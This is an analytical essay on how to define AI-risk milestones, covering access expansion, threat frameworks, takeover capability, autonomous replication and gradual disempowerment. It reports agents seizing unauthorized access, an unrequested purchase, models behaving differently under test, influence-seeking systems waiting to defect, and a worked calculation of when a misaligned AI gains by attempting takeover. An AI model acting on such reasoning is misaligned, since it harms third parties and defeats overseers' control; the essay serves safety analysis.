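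ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run code. Astra built a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs that found routes, handled combat and modeled patrol movements. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools, and that its human testers had no such tools. But Astra made the tools itself once it could run code, so the tools available to a model depend partly on its own skill.

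### Access that nobody granted

The main objection to separating capability from power is that a capable model may be able to expand its own access as well as its tools. Suppose two models can only send and receive email. The weaker one answers customers' questions, while the stronger one persuades an employee to send it a password, uses the password to get into the company's cloud account, and rents more computers. Both models started with the same access, but the stronger one ends up with far more power because it is more capable.

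Stix and colleagues think it plausible that much more advanced systems will persuade or compel people to grant them more access, or get around restrictions in ways nobody can now foresee. They call it a "state of vulnerability" when a system has, or could acquire on its own, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents took access nobody had granted them when they attacked Hugging Face, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether they would also have manipulated the company's staff if that had been easiest.

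Capability alone doesn't determine whether a model will seek unauthorized access. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, never did. This suggests that training can make a model less inclined to seek unauthorized access even as it becomes better able to gain it.

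However, this is only one test, and OpenAI ran it on its own product. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that frontier models can often tell a test from real use, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next, as OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

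Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep AI of any capability as a tool by not giving it the power and autonomy to operate without human oversight. They expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and want regulators to strengthen those reasons where necessary. They say this has been true of products from self-driving cars to AI assistants, and they don't expect it to change suddenly when AI passes a threshold that people arbitrarily call AGI.

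Self-driving cars are a favorable example, though, because a crash is easy to see, the company may have to pay for it, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. The owner of a misaligned model that did excellent work while quietly collecting passwords would have no obvious reason to restrict it. Companies also have less business reason to restrict a model when the harm falls on strangers, as when a model under test breaks into another organization. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give systems more access, because a system that can do more is more useful.

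The answer is still partly persuasive, because the stronger model in the email example needed other people's defenses to fail. An employee had to reveal a password, and that password alone had to open a cloud account. A company can strengthen these defenses by training its staff, requiring a physical key and limiting spending. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people choose the access a system starts with. How much more it can get depends on its skill and inclinations and on those defenses, many of which belong to organizations that had no say in deploying it.

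### Stating risk by access

Stix and colleagues propose managing a system's surroundings because they think people know too little about which capabilities are dangerous. They found no consensus on which capabilities a loss of control requires, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be enough. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system that could survive and adapt on its own would also need to copy itself to be dangerous.

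Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes the proposal, which the organization calls the DAP framework after its three parts:

- The deployment context is what people use a system for, together with the setting in which they use it. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps choose the army's targets.
- Affordances, in this narrower use of the term, leave out permissions and cover only what the system has within reach, such as email or a computer on which it can run code.
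- Permissions are what people authorize the system to do with its affordances. A model might have access to a social media site to read posts, for example, but no permission to publish any.

Stix and colleagues advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions its task requires, and looking for ways one failure could spread to other systems. They suggest treating critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings. They would refuse some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

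Permissions that exist only as instructions are a weak protection. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on people's behalf, bought a product when a user had told it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before making purchases. Stix and colleagues class this as a "deviation", which is too minor and too easy to contain to count as a loss of control. But only instructions and training guarded against the purchase, whereas giving Operator no means of payment would have made it impossible.

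Developers already defend some of their models by pointing to the deployment context. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* cites Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, which examine nine pathways to catastrophic harm and rely heavily on monitoring and safeguards. A developer making this kind of argument has to show that the harm won't occur in the setting where people use the model, even if the model is capable of causing it. The argument can fail if the model is capable or deceptive enough to get past the safeguards, so the developer still needs to know how capable the model is.

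The same question arises for the DAP framework. Decision-makers using it are meant to consider every action that an affordance could enable. But what a model can do with email depends on how persuasive it is, so a reviewer who underestimates its persuasiveness may approve unsafe email access. Stix and colleagues recognize this limit. They recommend the framework for now and the near future, but expect difficulties once systems can persuade people to give them more access.

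### Conditions that a tester can change

Both kinds of milestone depend on deployment conditions. Cotra's definition of transformative AI assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, and a hacking score depends on the harness, tools and budget used in the test. The conditions in a capability test are easier to vary, because a tester can change the harness and rerun the test within days, while nobody can rerun a country's economy under different labor laws.

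Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model could steal an employee's login details. It builds a copy of its own network and tests the model there, with and without email, and with and without the ability to run code.

| | Can't run code | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
| No email | 0% | 5% |
| Email | 10% | 60% |

Email access raises the success rate by 10 percentage points for a model that can't run code and by 55 points for one that can. If a product team asks for email access for a model that already runs code, the laboratory can therefore estimate how much granting it would raise the risk, provided the copy of the network is realistic. The laboratory could also repeat the test with stronger defenses, such as physical security keys, before deciding.

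A capability definition loses this advantage if it doesn't state the conditions under which the system must perform. Many definitions of AGI require a system to outperform people but don't specify whether it may use the internet, how long it may take or whether anyone checks its work. Two laboratories could test the same model against such a definition and honestly report opposite results.

An impact definition can also state its conditions, as Cotra's does. An economist could then change them, for instance by assuming that firms use the software in only half of the places where it would be profitable. But the result would be an estimate of growth from a model of the economy, not from a trial of the software, so it wouldn't show what the software could do with a stolen password.

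## When is a prerequisite defined by the harm it is meant to predict?

A tester can measure how often a model steals a password without knowing what harm would follow. Some milestones can't be measured this way, because the harm is part of their definition.

Suppose people worry that AI will black out a country's power grid. They could define a milestone in any of these ways:

- By the harm itself: AI has blacked out a national grid.
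- By the ability to cause the harm: AI is able to black out a national grid.
- By independent abilities: AI can find unknown flaws in the software that runs substations, write programs that exploit them, and stay unnoticed in a company's network for a month.

Suppose a threat model is meant to predict whether an AI system will cause a blackout. If the milestone is the blackout itself, then "if the milestone arrives, the grid goes down" is true by definition and predicts nothing. If the milestone is the ability to cause a blackout, the same sentence could be false, because a system with that ability might never use it. Knowing that such a system exists is informative about the risk, but an engineer still wouldn't know which skills to test for. Defining the milestone as a list of skills solves that problem, but the claim that a system with those skills could cause a blackout might be wrong,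 for example because the grid's operators can run the substations by hand.

A quick way to check whether a prerequisite claim is circular is to replace the milestone with its definition. If the milestone is defined as the ability to black out the grid, the claim becomes "the ability to black out the grid is a prerequisite for blacking out the grid", which is true but uninformative. If it is defined as the ability to find unknown flaws, the claim is not circular and may well be false, because operators often leave known flaws unrepaired.

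### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wanted a concept that didn't depend on human-level intelligence, because they thought AI might cause human extinction without reaching it. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. The required scale of change roughly matches transformative AI, so the new element is that people can't stop or reverse it.

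Defining a prerequisite as prepotent AI is circular when the harm is losing control of the future, because people by definition can't stop a prepotent system once someone has deployed it, but not when the harm is extinction, since people might survive a change they couldn't stop.

Because Critch and Krueger leave extinction out of their definition of a prepotent system, they can argue separately that people probably wouldn't survive one. Humans need oxygen, water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and radiation levels, whereas machines already work under the ocean and on Mars. Many large changes to the Earth would eventually leave one of these human needs unmet if they continued. An arbitrary prepotent system would therefore probably be deadly, just as an arbitrary planet would be. One can object that developers don't choose their systems arbitrarily. Critch and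 Krueger accept that enough care might keep people alive, but they leave open how much would be needed.

Their next term, "misaligned prepotent AI", again includes extinction in its definition. It means a prepotent system whose deployment would make the human species unable to survive, so deploying one dooms humanity by definition. This sense of "misaligned" is unusual, because it excludes a system that keeps everyone alive in comfortable captivity against its developers' wishes. A sharp line is reasonable in a work about extinction, and Critch and Krueger suggest that a different one might suit other purposes. But the term can't serve as a warning sign, because anyone applying it would first have to know that deploying the system would cause extinction.

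Critch and Krueger also describe three kinds of ability that might make a system prepotent:

- Technological autonomy is the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists and engineers in independent research.
- Replication speed is the ability to copy itself and consume resources too quickly for people to intervene. They compare this to a virus, which can kill an animal without being cleverer than it, as long as it gets past the immune system.
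- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

These milestones are much closer to something a laboratory could test, but only technological autonomy is defined without reference to the harm. "Too quickly for people to intervene" assumes that people have already failed to stop the system. Using a stated rate instead, such as the number of copies doubling every week, would remove that assumption and let analysts ask separately whether people can respond to growth at that speed.

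### Advantage over whom?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. The definition is based on ability, and Bostrom treats whether the holder would use the advantage as a separate question.

A definition based on decisive advantage doesn't specify any skills, and whether an AI meets it depends partly on rivals. The same model might give one country a decisive advantage in March and none in June, after another country has finished an equally good model.

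"Takeover-capable AI", a looser term from discussions of AI risk, has the same problem. One version covers AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if it tried and nobody else had powerful AI. One objection is that whether an AI meets this definition depends mostly on the assumption about everybody else. A leading AI company with no rivals, now or later, might have a 25% chance of dominating the world because it could build much better systems. Its present models might then count as takeover-capable even though they couldn't take over anything themselves.

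Another version of the prerequisite is met when an AI is so capable that governments could no longer prevent a takeover by intervening over the next few months. This is close to Kokotajlo's point of no return, which he also defines by a loss, but he uses it as a deadline, not a warning sign. To apply this version, a tester would have to assess the governments as well as the model.

The ability to take over also comes in degrees. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, whether a misaligned system has reason to attempt a takeover depends more on its chance of success. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to work for people at 40, and being caught and shut down at 0. It gains by trying only if its chance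 of success is above 40%. If "takeover-capable" means having at least a 25% chance of success, systems with 30% and 90% chances both qualify, but the first has no reason to try and the second has a strong one. An estimate of how often "takeover-capable" systems attempt a takeover therefore means little unless it specifies how capable they are.

### Two categories in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. (Part of the self-improvement threshold measures an effect, which raises a different problem.) It also lists "research categories", for which OpenAI was still working out threat models and tests. Two of these categories are partly defined by the harm they are meant to predict.

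Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions "sufficient to realize a 'High' threat model", such as a cyberattack. The definition doesn't specify how long the series is or what skills it involves, but the framework partly defines "High". In cybersecurity, a model can reach that level by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tester can build such a target and let the model attack it, so the definition of long-range autonomy is about as usable as the threat model it refers to.

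The two conditions, reaching the High level and having long-range autonomy, overlap. A model that reaches the High level by automating whole attacks already comes close to having long-range autonomy, so requiring autonomy as well adds little. Under the framework, a model can also reach the High level by automatically finding and exploiting important software flaws. Requiring autonomy adds more in that case, because such a model might still need a person to plan the attack.

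The other category, autonomous replication and adaptation, is harder to use. It covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources, and commit illegal activities that "collectively constitute causing severe harm". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only the last of these abilities is defined by harm. A model that copied itself onto 10,000 rented computers and paid its own bills for a year wouldn't meet the definition unless it could also commit crimes that cause harm on this scale. The model must also have these abilities without relying on capabilities from the three main areas, presumably to avoid counting the same danger twice. A model that could survive only by hacking might therefore fall outside the category.

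OpenAI's listed response is to promote autonomous replication to a fully tracked category. If OpenAI waited until a model met the definition, it would make this change only once the model could kill or badly injure thousands of people, or do comparable damage.

In OpenAI's defense, it presents these entries as unfinished. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that research categories don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking, which include being able to measure the capability. A rough placeholder is better than no entry, but OpenAI has had time to improve it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing cybersecurity threshold.

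The table classifies the definitions discussed so far.

| Milestone | What the definition contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned prepotent AI | The harm (extinction), once someone deploys it | Whether anyone will build and deploy it |
| Prepotent AI | The harm, if that means loss of control | Whether people would survive |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The ability to cause the harm | Which skills provide it, and whether the holder would use it |
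| Takeover-capable AI | The ability to cause the harm | Which skills provide it, and whether the system would try |
| Long-range autonomy | The ability to cause the harm, by way of another threat model | How long the series of actions must be |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Four independent abilities plus the ability to cause the harm | Which crimes, and by what route |
| Technological autonomy | An independent ability | Whether it would make a system unstoppable |

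### A tenfold error

Circular definitions are most misleading when someone takes a probability that belongs to one definition and uses it with another. Let C be the arrival of AI with some stated set of abilities, and suppose the harm can't happen without it. An analyst thinks C has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, and that the harm has a 10% chance of following if it does. The risk is

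P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm given C) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

The analyst now redefines C as "AI that causes the harm". The harm is certain given C, so P(harm | C) rises from 0.1 to 1. But C now happens only when the harm does, so P(C) must fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the risk is still 0.05. If the analyst keeps the old P(C), the calculation gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which overstates the risk tenfold. Combining the new P(C) with the old P(harm | C) gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which understates it tenfold.

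Defining C as AI that *can* cause the harm gives intermediate probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI with the stated abilities can cause the harm, and a 25% chance that AI that can cause it does so.

| What C means | P(C) | P(harm given C) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the stated abilities | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| AI able to cause the harm | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| AI that causes the harm | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

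All three definitions are consistent but not equally useful. The full calculation is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, and people can work on each factor separately. Better defenses might halve the 0.4, and better training might halve the 0.25. Someone who knows only that "AI that causes the harm" has a 5% chance of arriving can't tell which factors to work on.

The same mistake is easy to make with published forecasts. Critch and Krueger quote a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a combined 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. Multiplying these gives about a 2.5% chance of both, though this is rough because the survey summarized the two answers differently. A writer who used "superintelligence" first for the machines in the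 survey and then for machines that wipe people out could easily attach the 50% to the second meaning and overstate the risk twentyfold.

"Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. Stix and colleagues collect many definitions of it, and estimates of how often loss of control ends in catastrophe would vary widely depending on which one is used. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines it to include a system deviating from its operators' rules, which could cover an unauthorized purchase. The 2025 statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety includes "posing catastrophic and existential risks" in its definition, so an escape that endangered nobody wouldn't count. Stuart Russell's definition refers to a "sufficiently capable machine", and a tester would have to ask what the machine must be capable enough to do.

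### Starting from the harm

People should still consider the harm when they write a milestone, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) makes a good case for starting with it. Meta first lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then describes threat scenarios that could produce each one, and finally identifies the capabilities each scenario would require.

Meta's main reason for starting from outcomes is that they change less than capabilities do. Any list of worrying skills will need revision as models improve, but people will still want to prevent an engineered pandemic. This approach also helps the company set priorities and keeps it from treating a skill as dangerous merely because someone could misuse it. For example, graduate-level knowledge of biology helps with making a biological weapon, but many thousands of students have it and are harmless.

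This method isn't circular as long as analysts use the harm only to decide which capabilities matter, and testers then measure those capabilities.

The 2025 framework didn't fully keep to this. Its highest threshold applied to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is a judgment about the harm, not a test result. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that the meaning of "uniquely" is unclear and that the framework covers only deliberate misuse. The first objection is serious because if a competitor's model could enable the same scenario, Meta's model might not meet the threshold, however dangerous it was.

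Meta also reasoned that each threat scenario is an essential part of the path to the outcome, so a model that can't enable the scenario can't be used to cause the catastrophe. The scenario is a prerequisite only if every path to the outcome goes through it. The framework elsewhere describes its scenarios as "potentially sufficient", which doesn't imply that they are necessary. Breaking into a fully patched corporate network is one way to cause enormous losses, but a criminal could also cause them through fraud.

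Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier version in April 2026, partly fixes this problem. The main standard is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning be a material factor in it. Meta also now concludes that a model poses a moderate or lower risk of hacking on a catastrophic scale if, in every category of challenge, it has less than a 75% chance of solving simple hacking challenges within ten attempts. Testers can apply this threshold without deciding whether anyone would die. If the attempts are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds on only 13% of single attempts would reach 75%, so the threshold is low, which is appropriate for a first check.

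The new version also covers loss of control. Meta names two failures, in which people lose the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment or to monitor its behavior afterwards. It doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it thinks nobody can foresee. In a footnote, Meta assumes that a system beyond human control can't realistically be expected always to perform as intended, and that catastrophic harm would eventually result if it stopped doing so. One could dispute this, since a company might lose the ability to monitor a model that then behaved well for decades. But because Meta states this as an assumption, separate from the definition, a critic can give it a lower probability and recalculate the risk.

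Some circularity remains. For a scenario in which AI disables or corrupts its monitors, Meta lists the "ability to disable or corrupt oversight mechanisms" as one of the capabilities, which only repeats the scenario. Meta's first test for this scenario is much better. It checks whether a model can do a main task and a competing side task at once without doing much worse on the main task. A model might pass long before it could defeat a real monitor, so the test could give some warning.

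Starting from outcomes can also leave out serious harms, such as those nobody knows how to simulate. Meta includes an outcome only if testers can simulate a scenario for it and its effects are immediate or irreparable. It therefore treats the gradual loss of people's ability to supervise AI as a subject for further research rather than a main outcome.

### Rewriting autonomous replication

Repairing a circular prerequisite requires removing the harm from its definition, stating the remaining abilities with test conditions and a pass mark, and making the link to the harm a separate claim. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* follows part of this pattern. It describes a takeover scenario, lists the dangerous capabilities separately, and claims that such takeovers become possible once AI systems have those capabilities. Because that claim is separate from the list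 of capabilities, people can argue about whether it is true.

OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication is a good candidate for repair because most of it is already independent of the harm. A rewritten version might be:

*A model starts with a copy of its own weights, an email account and $1,000. Without human help, it gets copies of itself running on computers its developer doesn't control, earns enough to pay for them, and keeps at least one running for 30 days while a team of experts tries to shut them all down. It succeeds in at least one of 20 trials on a simulated internet.*

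The separate claim would be that a model with this ability could go on to cause severe harm. To defend it, someone would have to explain what the model could do with the computers and which other skills it would need.

The new definition keeps all four independent abilities in OpenAI's definition but drops the reference to crimes that amount to severe harm. It also drops the rule against using capabilities from the three main areas, because a model that survives by hacking is at least as worrying as one that survives by paying its own expenses. Some models that can't hurt anyone would meet the new definition, which is acceptable because the definition is meant to serve as a warning sign.

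The sum of money, the 30 days and the number of trials are all debatable, but people can settle these disagreements by considering what a real system would face. The pass mark is low because a real system might make many attempts. Even so, 20 trials may be too few, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of failing all of them. The laboratory would need 44 trials to reduce that chance to 1%.

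Sabotage inside the laboratory, which doesn't require self-replication, would still need a separate milestone.

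## For which threats is wide deployment itself a precondition?

Some threats work through society's reliance on AI, so a capable system that nobody uses doesn't pose them. For example, a model that is good at judging mortgages can't ruin a country's banks until the banks use it for that. By contrast, a model that can copy itself across the internet is dangerous even if it has no customers.

This is the best case for impact-defined milestones as prerequisites. It also shows that the first of the four tests for a usable prerequisite is too strict, because it requires a condition about the system and its affordances. Permission to approve loans is an affordance, but whether a bank still employs anyone who could approve loans without the system is a fact about the bank. The other three tests still apply, so someone must be able to check the reliance before the harm occurs, define it without mentioning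 the harm, and show that the threat depends on it.

### Getting what you can measure

Christiano describes one such threat in the first part of his 2019 blog post *What failure looks like*. He starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't do this, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is much more useful for goals that are easy to measure, since it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever raises the score.

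The threat then develops in stages:

1. Institutions set AI systems to work on measurable goals that stand in for what they care about. A police force uses reported crime in place of crime, and a company uses profit in place of value to its customers.
2. After a time, the easiest way to improve the measure is to cheat. The police system suppresses complaints and hides failures, and the company's system manipulates customers and regulators.
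3. People notice, then improve the measures or forbid particular abuses. This works until the systems become too complex for people to follow. People then give the job of correcting them to more AI, which also pursues something measurable.
4. Eventually millions of systems with simple goals collectively resist any large reform, and people can no longer steer society.

These systems only have to be better than people at raising a metric, and don't have to hack anything or plan a takeover. But the first stage requires deployment, because a policing model that learned to suppress complaints would harm nobody if it ran only in a simulation. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* summarizes the post in the same order, starting with systems that people deploy increasingly widely to enforce the law and run companies.

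Christiano adds, however, that if AI improves fast enough, wide deployment becomes less likely, and he expects essentially the same problems to occur inside an AI laboratory instead. A laboratory that let AI choose its experiments by a measurable score could lose control of its own research while the rest of the economy hardly used AI. The threat therefore requires that the people who make the important decisions rely on AI, and those people might all work for one company.

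In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argues that the intermediate stage is unstable. If AI systems were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and undo most of the damage. If people had already lost the power to do that, they would lose nearly all control. Shulman also complains that the post obscures how the story ends, with AI in command of armed force. Christiano accepts that the stage could be brief, and guesses that robots might take over about a year after things went wrong. An annual survey of institutions' reliance on AI might then appear only once before the takeover. Christiano focuses on this stage anyway because he thinks it is the last chance to prevent the disaster.

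### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related threat that could arise even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because these institutions need people. People have some influence through voting and boycotts, but they also have influence because nothing runs without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

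In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Firms therefore need people to make things and to buy them. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to use it, and a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, workers spend less, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

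States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that antagonizes them too much may fall. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police could ignore its citizens at less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their people.

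Kulveit and colleagues argue that state intervention, such as taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, would only move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would come to depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them.

This threat is an awkward case for anyone asking what a misaligned system must be able to do, because the systems need not be misaligned. They must be able to do people's jobs at a competitive price, and firms and states must then actually replace people with them. A laboratory could own a system equal to every worker and official in the country, and as long as it stayed switched off, everyone would keep their jobs and their votes would count for as much as before. (Some effects could start earlier. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon have.)

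The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which its author calls rough notes. The author agrees that people would stop earning wages, but points out that some people would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners, and if they do earn something, governments can tax it. Power would be dangerously concentrated, but a few people would still be in charge. The author guesses that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

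Kulveit replies in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so more depends on the state. He also doubts that formal power will remain real power. British customs officers still collect revenue in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a violent AI takeover. The objection makes the monarchy a poor example of gradual loss, but the monarchy still shows that an office can keep its title after losing its power.

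The notes also argue that a gradual harm leaves time to respond, and that people could wait until they understood it better. This is reasonable if someone is measuring the right thing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who noticed the problem would struggle to act, because companies profiting from AI would spend some of that money to influence politics and culture.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts make society too passive. He says they include feedback that worsens the risk but none that limits it, and show society sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. That is a little harsh, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance as remedies, though they treat these as stopgaps. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict, just as a rumor of bankruptcy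 can cause a run on a healthy bank. If he is right, reliance on AI may stall or reverse, and society could reach a milestone that later ceases to hold.

These critics dispute who would lose influence and whether anyone would resist. None of them suggests that the process could finish without wide deployment.

### Is growth the right measure even here?

Threats that work through reliance on AI require a measure of that reliance, and GDP is a poor one. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence while the economy grows quickly by ordinary measures, as more and more of its activity goes to AI systems' own needs. In Christiano's story, growth is even less informative, because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the systems pursue.

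Reliance on AI can also rise without economic growth. For example, an AI system could take over 90% of a country's loan approvals. If the loan officers it replaced retired, the software cost as much as their salaries had, and the same people got the same loans, total output wouldn't change. The share of working hours in which people use AI, which Narayanan put at 3.5% at most for the United States, might not change either, because nobody would spend working hours using a system that approves loans by itself.

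The bad loans would now come all at once, though. Suppose each officer had a 1% chance in any year of adopting a disastrous lending rule, independently of the others. With thousands of officers, about 1% of loans would go wrong every year. If the model also has a 1% chance, the long-run average is still 1%, but in 99 years out of 100 only about 0.1% of loans go wrong, all approved by the remaining officers, and in the other year about 90% do. Until then, the banks would look safer than before, which would encourage them to rely on the model even more.

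The table compares several measures for this country, assuming that the retired officers earned 0.1% of national income and that training a new one takes two years. Kulveit and colleagues propose the second, third and fourth measures in some form.

| Measure | Reading in the loan example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | No change | Can be zero or high while reliance rises |
| Share of decisions delegated | 90% of loan approvals | Counts a person who signs everything as a human decision |
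| Labor's share of income | Falls from 60% to 59.9% | Barely moves when the automated job is small but vital |
| AI's share of GDP | 0.1% | Measures what AI costs, not what depends on it |
| Ease of withdrawal | Lending falls by 90% and takes two years to recover | Hard to learn without switching the system off |

The share of decisions delegated to AI is a much better measure than GDP here, but it is easy to misstate. A bank could report that people make all its decisions even if a manager signs every approval a model recommends. An auditor could check by adding obviously bad recommendations to the ones the manager reviews and counting how many the manager rejects.

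Labor's share of income is a better measure for gradual disempowerment than for the loan example, because gradual disempowerment concerns how much firms and states need people's work. The share stayed near 60% for over a century in the United States, so a fall to 40% would be striking. But it can't settle the argument about ownership. If the share fell to zero and a few people owned everything, Kulveit would say people had lost the source of their influence, while his critic would say the owners still had theirs.

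The closest measure of how dangerous reliance on a model has become is how easily an institution could stop using it. Two banks might each delegate 90% of their approvals to a model, but one has kept its former officers in other jobs and could bring them back within a week. A regulator could tell the banks apart by making each run without the model for a day, much as hospitals test their backup generators. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast, AXRP, Christiano gave two reasons why people might eventually be unable to undo such changes: they would have no alternative, and the AI systems could stop them. A one-day test would reveal the first problem but might miss the second, because a system that would resist a real shutdown might cooperate with a test.

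### Systems that people must trust first

The second part of Christiano's post describes a threat that requires both reliance and a dangerous system. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well because doing so brings it more influence. At first, such systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice. A few may misbehave early. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping these small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into acting.

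In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many failed together. Influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave as intended. He expects the breakdown to come during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off others. It could also be bloodless, for example if generals gave an order and the automated army ignored it. He thinks the main difference from an ordinary accident would be that people were left with capable systems they couldn't get rid of.

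This threat requires both influence-seeking systems and wide deployment. An influence-seeking system that manages one shop can do only limited harm, such as stealing from the till. If a country runs its power grid on simple controllers, their failure may cause a terrible blackout, but they won't resist when engineers replace them.

### Five threats

The table lists what five threats require. *RepliBench* tests parts of the second threat. For the fifth, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a route in which AI becomes capable, people use it widely, it displaces workers, and those workers can no longer afford what they need to live.

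| Threat | Capability needed | Deployment needed | Milestone that can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of control from inside a laboratory | Situational awareness, stealth, and skill at hacking or AI research | Internal deployment, with access to the code and computers that build new models | Capability, tested with the laboratory's own tools and permissions |
| Autonomous replication | Getting money and computers, running copies and surviving attempts at shutdown | A running copy with an internet connection | Capability, with a stated budget and pass mark |
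| Large cyberattack | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, and sustaining a long attack | A running copy with an internet connection | Capability, tested on realistic copies of defended networks |
| Failure of AI-run institutions | Doing the job well enough to win trust, and recognizing when misbehavior would succeed | Many institutions depend on similar systems and can't quickly replace them | Joint |
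| Gradual loss of human influence | Doing most of the work of employees, officials and soldiers at a competitive price | Firms and states have actually replaced people | Impact, measured by reliance |

The threats in the first three rows require some deployment, but not adoption by society. A cyberattack, for example, can succeed against victims who don't use AI, as long as their software has flaws.

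In the last row, reaching the impact milestone implies the capability, because firms can't replace most of their staff with systems that can't do the work. A capability test is still useful there, since it could show that replacement had become possible years before it happened. The threat in the fourth row requires both heavy reliance by institutions and systems able to plot against them. Institutions can rely heavily on systems without that ability, so evidence of reliance doesn't show whether the systems have it.

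### Writing a joint condition

A joint condition should state the capability and the reliance separately, each with its own test. For a model that controls electricity networks, it might be:

*Companies that supply at least 40% of a country's electricity customers use the model to control their networks, and in drills they need more than three days to restore normal service without it. With the controls those companies give it, the model can break their safety rules for an hour without their engineers noticing, in at least one of 20 simulated trials.*

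As in the rewritten definition of autonomous replication, the link to the harm (here a catastrophic blackout) is a separate claim. The numbers are only examples, and a country with good emergency generators might reasonably choose ten days instead of three.

Both halves of the condition must be true of the same system. The condition isn't met if a laboratory has a model that can deceive engineers but the grid runs on an older program that can't. A laboratory model that could break into the grid and replace the older program would also be dangerous, but that route requires hacking skill and doesn't require anyone to trust the model.

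Analysts should also report when each half of the joint condition is met, because the whole condition holds only from the later date. If the model gains the ability in 2029 and the companies come to depend on it in 2033, anyone tracking the ability has four years to persuade the companies to keep their manual controls.

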